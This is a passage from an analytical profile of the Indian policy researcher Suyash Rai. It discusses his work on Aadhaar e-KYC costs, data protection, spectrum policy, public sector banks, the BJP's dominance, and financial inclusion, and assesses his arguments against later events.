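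Later figures suggest that the 80% was plausible but depended heavily on what UIDAI charged. *Aadhaar* (2017), by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, put the cost of a check at 40 rupees without e-KYC and 5 with it, a saving of 87.5%. But UIDAI was not yet charging for the service. Its first fee, 20 rupees in 2019, would have raised the cost with e-KYC to 25 rupees and cut the saving to under 40%. Firstpost's *Aadhaar authentication fee slashed to enable entities leverage its infrastructure* later reported a fee of 3 rupees, which would bring the saving back to 80%. The fee mattered less for firms with expensive paper checks. Swarajya's *Businesses to save via Aadhaar* put the cost without Aadhaar at 150 to 200 rupees.

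The Carnegie Endowment lists Rai as a member of UIDAI's committee on pricing Aadhaar-based services, but gives no dates, and the committee's recommendations are not on record. India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, later criticised UIDAI for waiting so long to charge. According to the auditor's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), UIDAI carried out about 6.37 billion free e-KYC checks between September 2016 and March 2019, 94% of them for telecom firms and banks. At 20 rupees a check, the telecom firms and banks would have owed about 120 billion rupees, though they would surely have made fewer checks if charged. UIDAI replied that Aadhaar was meant to improve government, not to raise revenue, and that it had been waiting for the courts to settle the law. The auditors rejected this defence because the Aadhaar Act provided for a fee.

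Readers of the 2014 post raised objections about privacy and reliability that Rai and his colleagues had hardly discussed. One scoffed at their claim that firms would get "error-free data" and cited tests in which some fingerprint systems rejected many genuine users after a few weeks. The CAG also found that Aadhaar's biometric systems regularly missed their targets for both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections. A pensioner whose fingerprint fails cannot benefit from a 15-second check unless the firm still accepts paper.

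In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar scheme but struck down the provision that let private companies use the database. UIDAI began promoting offline verification, in which a customer shows a digitally signed file or a QR code and the firm never queries the database (Truecopy Credentials, 2018). The government restored part of the old system with an ordinance in March 2019 and an Act that July. The United Nations telecoms agency, ITU, noted in *e-KYC use cases in digital financial services* that the 2019 rules reopened e-KYC to digital finance providers and telecom companies. Much of the business that interested Rai therefore became possible again, after an interruption not foreseen in the 2014 post.

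### A narrower data protection law

In 2017 the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. The government had already appointed a committee to draft a data protection law under B. N. Srikrishna, who had earlier chaired the FSLRC. The committee's *White Paper on Data Protection* leaned towards a long list of rights and a powerful regulator, and many of the people it consulted wanted to go further. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Data Protection*, an essay based on his comments to the committee, Rai (2018) argued for fewer rights and a less powerful regulator.

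Rai based his argument about state capacity on a framework from the development scholars Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, which classifies public tasks by how much judgement they need and how many separate decisions they involve. A few capable people can make the judgements needed to set interest rates, while immunisation takes huge numbers of workers who follow a routine. Data protection is harder because officials would have to make difficult judgements about a great many firms, such as whether a wealth manager needs all the data it collects.

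Rai feared that a new regulator with too much to do would never become good at anything. It might copy the procedures of foreign regulators without achieving their results, or impose bans and heavy fines to look effective. It would also have access to a great deal of personal data. Because politicians could not easily take back rights once they had granted them, he wanted to start small and add powers as the regulator proved itself.

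Under his proposal, the regulator would focus on informed consent and minimum security standards. People could ask whether a firm held their data, see it and correct it, for a reasonable fee. Rai left out the right to move data to another firm, the right to be forgotten and the right to refuse a purely automated decision. The regulator would give the most attention to health, education and finance, and less to social media, while users of games would be responsible for their own choices. Existing regulators such as the RBI would enforce the law in their own sectors.

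He also worried that strong protection would make people careless. A bank regulator controls the number of banks, but users can create personal data without limit, and he thought they would share more of it if they expected the state to protect them. This argument is the weakest part of the essay. People often cannot tell what an app will do with their data, so making them bear the consequences may teach them little. The argument also fits poorly with his position on Uber, where he wanted to hold the company responsible because it was better placed to manage the risk.

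The committee went the other way. PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018* describes a broad Bill that covered government and private bodies, including firms incorporated abroad. Parliament never passed it. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament did pass in 2023, is closer to Rai's proposal on individual rights but very different on the regulator:

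| Issue | Rai's proposal, 2018 | The Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main individual rights | Confirmation, access and correction | Access, correction, erasure and redress of complaints |
| Moving data; refusing automated decisions | No right | No right |
| Firms abroad | Outside the law unless they process data in India | Covered if they offer goods or services to people in India |
| Small firms | Exempt | Government may exempt some firms, including start-ups |
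| Regulator | Independent authority that writes regulations after consultation | Board that decides cases, while the government writes the rules |
| Government bodies | Covered, with the regulator as adviser and auditor | Government may exempt its own agencies |

Rai wanted a modest but independent regulator, with a majority of outside members on its board. Under the Act, the central government appoints the Data Protection Board. According to BasisPoint Insight's *Central KYC 2.0*, the government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and enforcement is due in May 2027. Until then, there is no way to tell whether the new board can manage even this narrower law.

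### Radio spectrum without an auction

Rai's last post in this period was about two very high radio frequency bands, the V-band (57 to 64 GHz) and the E-band (71 to 76 and 81 to 86 GHz). They carry a lot of data over short distances, from about 200 metres to 3 km. A phone company can use them for "backhaul", the link between a mobile tower and the rest of its network, where laying fibre through a crowded old city would be slow and expensive. The V-band can also carry a very fast form of Wi-Fi.

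*The economics of releasing the V-band and E-band spectrum in India* (Banerjee, Mishra and Rai, 2018) summarised a working paper the three wrote with Dhiraj Muttreja. Wireless data use in India had grown 24-fold between 2014 and 2017, and mobile networks were congested. The country had about 36,000 public Wi-Fi hotspots, out of more than 12 million worldwide.

The government was considering assigning the bands without an auction, but it was nervous because the Supreme Court had cancelled mobile licences in the "2G" case over irregularities in how officials had handed them out. The court later clarified that the government need not auction every public resource, provided that its method was fair, transparent and served a social purpose. Banerjee and colleagues recommended two options under which no official would choose favoured companies: requiring no licence, as with ordinary Wi-Fi, or letting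 anyone use the bands after registering their equipment in a public database.

They argued that an auction collects part of the profit phone companies expect to make, but much of the benefit goes to others, such as customers who get cheaper and faster internet or firms that invent new uses. High fees would mean fewer links and less of that benefit. Without them, the government could still tax the extra business. They cited a study that valued the use of unlicensed radio tags in the American clothing industry, a use nobody would have planned for, at about $100 billion a year.

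The radio tags are a success chosen in hindsight. Banerjee and colleagues admitted that they lacked the data to estimate the monetary value of the benefits in India, so they could not show that open access would be better than an auction, or how much revenue the government would give up.

The government took a long time to decide. In December 2023 the Broadband India Forum's *BIF Response to TRAI CP on Assignment of Spectrum in E&V Bands* (2023) was still telling the telecom regulator how much licence-free V-band spectrum other economies had. That month Parliament passed a telecommunications law that let the government assign backhaul spectrum without an auction, which settled part of the argument in principle. But the regulator still had to work out terms for the E and V bands, and in June 2025 the electronics industry body ICEA (2025) was answering another of its consultations on how to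 assign them.

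## Carnegie India, the newsletter and the press columns

By April 2019, Rai was working at Carnegie India. Its political economy programme studies economic and regulatory policy, the design of public institutions, relations between politics and business, and sectors such as finance and land. He had covered much of this at NIPFP, but he now wrote more about politics and for a wider audience. He does not appear to have published anything of his own on artificial intelligence.

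Rai was both deputy director and a fellow when he recorded Carnegie India's *Demystifying India's Financial Sector with Suyash Rai*, a podcast with the historian Srinath Raghavan. The episode is undated but was probably recorded in 2019, since Raghavan refers to the 2018 default of IL&FS, an infrastructure lender, as having happened "last year". In December 2024 Rai signed a blog post as a fellow of Carnegie India and a visiting research fellow at the xKDR Forum, another research group. The Carnegie Endowment now lists him as a former fellow but gives no leaving date. He probably left around the end of 2024 or in the months that followed.

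The CEPT Research and Development Foundation (CRDF) in Ahmedabad calls Rai "Director", which almost certainly refers to a board seat rather than his main job. CEPT University set up the foundation to manage consulting, contract research and training, according to the university's *CEPT Research & Development Foundation (CRDF)*. Infyner's *Cept Research & Development Foundation*, a copy of company records, lists Rai as one of five board directors since 4 October 2023, when he was still at Carnegie. CRDF's *Pritika Hingorani* gives the same title to a board member who runs another organisation's Indian business. According to CRDF's *Darshan Parikh*, Parikh manages the foundation's operations. Rai's current main job is not on record.

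### Why the banks got into trouble

*Regulation in India* (Rai, 2019), a chapter on banking for a book from Hart, began with how heavily India depends on its banks. In March 2016 they supplied 45.5% of all borrowing by non-financial firms and 51.6% of borrowing by private ones. Bank deposits had grown from 41.4% of GDP to 67.8% in twenty years. At 103.6 trillion rupees, they were nearly eight times the money in mutual funds and the pension system. When banks stop lending, Indian companies therefore have few other places to borrow. For Rai, this dependence is why bank regulation is such an important job for the state.

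His conversation with Raghavan was mainly about how badly the state had done that job. Rai traced the trouble to a boom between 1999 and 2008, when bank credit grew by more than 20% a year after inflation, enough to increase lending fivefold in nine years. Companies had borrowed expecting India to keep growing for decades, as China had, and many could not service their debts when growth slowed. The RBI then allowed four or five schemes for restructuring the loans, which let banks put off admitting how many had gone bad, and a proper count began only in 2015.

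Rai called the result a public sector banking crisis. Around 16% of public sector banks' loans were non-performing, meaning borrowers were far behind on payments, compared with about 4% at private banks. Bank lending to infrastructure had grown 80-fold in less than a decade, though from a low base, because specialised development lenders had previously done most of this lending. Public sector banks were poorly prepared for this work. They moved staff every three years between rural, international and corporate banking, so few employees learned to judge whether a power station would be financially viable. The banks relied on outside consultants instead.

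Raghavan asked whether politicians had pressed the banks to lend to their friends. Rai said there was no evidence of specific phone calls, but he thought private dealings between a bank and a borrower favour big companies anyway. A large firm with a persuasive story can help a banker meet his targets with a single loan of 10 billion rupees. If the same firm had to sell bonds, many investors would examine the project and one of them might spot a problem.

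The gap between 16% and 4% does not isolate the effect of state ownership. The government was promoting infrastructure, and a private bank that financed the same projects might have lost just as much. Rai would probably answer that this is part of the problem, because a government can put more pressure on its own banks than on private ones.

State ownership also kept depositors calm. When a scandal cut Punjab National Bank's market value by a third in one day, no branch had a run, because customers assumed that taxpayers would cover any losses. Rai thought this left little incentive to regulate such a bank properly. He also predicted that selling the public sector banks immediately would set off runs on them, because depositors would lose that assurance. Deposit insurance would not prevent this. The limit was then 100,000 rupees per depositor, which fully covered 92% of accounts but only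 about 28% of the money. Depositors would have good reason to withdraw the other 72% early, and even insured customers of a failed bank had to wait more than a year for payment.

He therefore wanted India to pass a resolution law first and then gradually reduce the government's stake to below 50%, one bank at a time. The order makes sense, but the government had dropped its resolution Bill in 2018, so following his advice would have meant postponing most privatisation until Parliament passed such a law.

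He also complained about the RBI's many roles. An investor who buys a ten-year company bond can lose money if the company defaults or if interest rates rise. A foreign investor can also lose money if the rupee falls. To keep only the risks they want, investors need working markets in currencies and derivatives as well as bonds. SEBI regulated corporate bonds of more than a year, while the RBI regulated shorter ones, currencies and many derivatives. The RBI also managed the government's debt and owned the exchange on which government bonds trade.

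Rai proposed moving the regulation of all these markets to SEBI, which had overseen the growth of India's successful stock exchanges, and taking debt management away from the RBI so that it could concentrate on inflation. His proposal was close to the FSLRC's plan but kept SEBI as a separate regulator. The success of the stock exchanges is encouraging but limited evidence for his proposal. Rai said that bond investors also need to trust the government not to borrow recklessly or let inflation rise, which SEBI cannot ensure.

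### Two columns on the slowdown

Rai also made some of these arguments in the press. According to CRDF, he has written for the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Indian Express* and the magazine *Seminar*. On 10 October 2019 the news site ThePrint published his article *BJP Govt Needs a Long View on Economy* (Rai 2019). The economy had been slowing for five quarters, the RBI was cutting interest rates, and the government of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had just restructured corporate income tax and taken several other measures. Rai described these efforts as frantic and argued that quick fixes would bring no more than a "sugar high".

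His account of the banks gives one reason to share his doubts. When the RBI cuts rates, a bank short of capital may still not lend more, and cheaper loans do little for a company that is borrowing mainly to repay old ones. A tax cut leaves profitable companies with more money but does not help them if a stalled power project still owes them payment.

The following January, Rai (2020), *Before Modi Govt Can Hope to Fix India's Economy*, called the annual budget presentation melodramatic and full of hype, and said the government should put its own budgeting in order before trying to repair the economy. He had explained to Raghavan why this matters in practice. If the government suddenly borrows an extra 3% of GDP, interest rates rise and existing bondholders lose money, so investors who fear such surprises will lend for a year or two but not for thirty.

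The pandemic reached India within months of both columns and caused a far bigger slump. It also forced governments everywhere into emergency spending. India's later growth figures therefore cannot show whether the 2019 measures would have produced only a "sugar high".

### Ideas and Institutions

Rai had more room in "Ideas and Institutions", the newsletter he produced with Anirudh Burman, a Carnegie India colleague who had also co-written the 2014 post on regulatory guidance. In *Special Issue*, Rai and Burman (2022) chose seven essays and seven reviews from that year, and they made another selection for 2023. The pieces covered subjects including public finance, farming, labour markets and cities. Carnegie India has since discontinued the newsletter. Its website describes the newsletter as both monthly and fortnightly, but issue 28 came out on 5 April 2023 and issue 31 on 17 May, so it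 was fortnightly by then.

A typical issue had one essay on current affairs and one review of a book or a body of research. Rai and Burman signed their pieces separately. In the April issue, for example, Burman wrote about whether India should keep criminal penalties for defamation, and Rai reviewed a book on the ethics of civil servants.

Rai's essay in Carnegie India's *Indian Electoral Politics* (2023) followed the Congress party's victory over the BJP in the state of Karnataka. He argued that the BJP's power was less secure than it looked. The party and its allies governed 15 states, down from 21 at one point in 2017. They would have governed fewer without "Operation Lotus", the nickname for the BJP's methods of winning over other parties' legislators without breaking the anti-defection law. Rai accepted that some of these methods could be challenged on legal and ethical grounds, and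 that the BJP had far more money than its rivals.

His main argument was that commentators were comparing the present with the years from 1989 to 2014, when no party dominated and coalitions governed. Courts and other unelected bodies find it easier to assert their independence in such a period, so almost any dominant party looks alarming by comparison. Rai preferred to compare the BJP with Congress at two earlier stages. He measured each party's strength in the states by its share of elected seats in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, because state legislators elect most of the chamber's members.

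| Period | Congress's position | Its share of elected Rajya Sabha seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 1966 | Governed the country and nearly every state | 72% to 85% |
| 1967 to 1989 | Usually governed the country but faced strong rivals in the states | 28% to 68% |

Rai thought the BJP's position resembled the later period. Politics was rough then too, with national governments using their emergency powers to suspend about 23 state governments that still had majorities. He also believed that Indira Gandhi had nationalised the banks mainly to gain control of their money. Yet Congress won more than three-quarters of lower-house seats in 1984 and had lost its majority by the end of the decade. Rai warned against using that period's abuses to excuse new ones. He wanted to show that dominance had ended before, even when opposing it must have seemed hopeless.

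He also cited a 2019 survey in which only 28.7% of respondents felt close to any party. Of those, 41.2% named the BJP, or about 12% of all respondents. The BJP won 37.4% of the vote that year, so many of its voters probably had no strong attachment to it. But people can vote for the same party for decades without feeling close to it, so the survey is weaker evidence of how easily they might switch.

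His use of a Pew survey from the same year is less convincing. The survey found that 70% of Indians were satisfied with how their democracy was working, against a median of 44% across 34 countries. Rai took this as a sign that voters felt powerful, but people who like the government may well be satisfied even if the opposition has no fair chance.

Rai worried that exaggerated accounts of India's decline would make the opposition despair and stop trying. At the next general election, in 2024, the BJP lost its majority in the lower house and had to rely on allies to stay in power. Rai had not forecast this, but it supports his view that voters could still punish a dominant party. It does not answer critics who were mainly concerned about the pressure on courts, journalists and opposition politicians between elections.

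In Rai and Burman (2023), *Reforming Criminal Defamation Law*, Rai reviewed *The Machinery of Government* by the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath. The review was about the officials who stay on when governments change. Elected politicians are supposed to decide what is in the public interest, while civil servants carry out their decisions without taking sides. In practice, officials have to make many judgements of their own. A food inspector who finds a dirty kitchen may be able to close the restaurant, fine the owner or give him a week to clean up, and no minister can check every such choice.

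Heath argues that civil servants should follow professional standards as well as orders. He bases these standards on efficiency, equality and liberty, three principles he thinks liberal states have already built into their institutions. Officials may rely on all three, but when these conflict, politicians should decide which matters most. For officials, equality therefore means treating citizens alike under the law, since redistribution is a political question, and liberty means being slow to overrule people's choices for their own good. Heath gives efficiency the most weight and defends cost-benefit analysis as a way for the state to reach results that markets would have produced if people had been able to make the necessary contracts.

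Rai admired the book, particularly its treatment of efficiency, which he thought working officials could use. He found the discussion of liberty less clear and wanted better criteria for deciding when the state may interfere. He also noted that Heath had written for stable democracies in which nearly everyone accepts the basic principles. Officials elsewhere may serve a state that does not fully control its territory, or a government ruling by emergency powers. Even in an established democracy, a new government may claim that it is only changing the order of the principles when it is abandoning one. Rai thought civil servants would find it very hard to tell the difference during a major political realignment, and he did not offer a test.

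Rai could have pressed Heath harder on efficiency. In Rai's summary, Heath treats efficiency as a moral principle because an efficient change makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Cost-benefit analysis is usually less demanding. It compares total gains with total losses, so a dam that earns a city 100 million rupees and costs farmers 60 million can pass even if nobody compensates the farmers. Rai had faced a similar problem in 2016, when he insisted that honest people's losses from demonetisation should count for much more than tax evaders' losses. Heath would mostly leave moral judgements of that kind to politicians.

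### Bank accounts that people did not use

In the last post on his Leap Blog page, Rai returned to finance for poor households, the subject of his first jobs. The post, *Digital transformation and the paradox of financial inclusion in India* (Rai, 2024), summarised *Economic Development and Digital Transformation*, a working paper he wrote for xKDR. Other developing countries were looking at India's "digital public infrastructure", shared systems such as Aadhaar on which governments and firms can build services. Aadhaar's supporters often credit it with bringing hundreds of millions of people into the banking system. To test this claim, Rai compared India's record from 2011 to 2021 with that of other middle-income countries.

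India had done better than the average middle-income country at getting people to open accounts, but far more of its accounts were inactive. Indians also used their accounts less for digital payments and for regular deposits and withdrawals. Rai attributed the rise in accounts mostly to orders from the government and the RBI, above all the Pradhan Mantri Jan Dhan Yojana, a national campaign to give every household a bank account. Customers did use Aadhaar to open accounts, but more by showing the card as an identity document than through e-KYC, the electronic identity check.

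In his view, the government wanted the accounts mainly to pay welfare benefits straight into them, which would reduce theft and make it clearer to voters whom to credit. An account designed to receive a subsidy may not suit a household that needs to save and borrow in tiny amounts. Banks also had little reason to improve the accounts, since they had to offer them with no minimum balance and no transaction fees.

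*Financial Inclusion as a Path to Equality* (2026), a paper on the website of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, gives e-KYC much more credit. It cites research that the electronic check cut the cost of acquiring a customer from $15–23 to $0.15–0.50, and concludes that this made it worthwhile for banks to open zero-balance accounts. But if most customers simply showed a card, as Rai found, few of the new accounts benefited from that saving. Lowering the cost of opening an account also does not make it profitable if the bank is not allowed to charge for running it. Rai's own view had changed somewhat since a 2014 post, in which he treated the cost of identity checks as a major obstacle to serving poor customers.

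The comparison with other countries supports Rai's finding on inactive accounts better than his explanation for it. India differed from the average middle-income country in many ways besides its orders to banks, and Rai wrote only that the gains "may have a lot to do with" coercion. His data also stop in 2021, and UPI payments have grown greatly since then. That growth could mean that many of the idle accounts have come into use, or that people who were already active now make many more payments, and figures on total transactions cannot show which. Rai recommended that governments building such systems pay more attention to what customers need and what firms can profitably offer, and rely less on orders.
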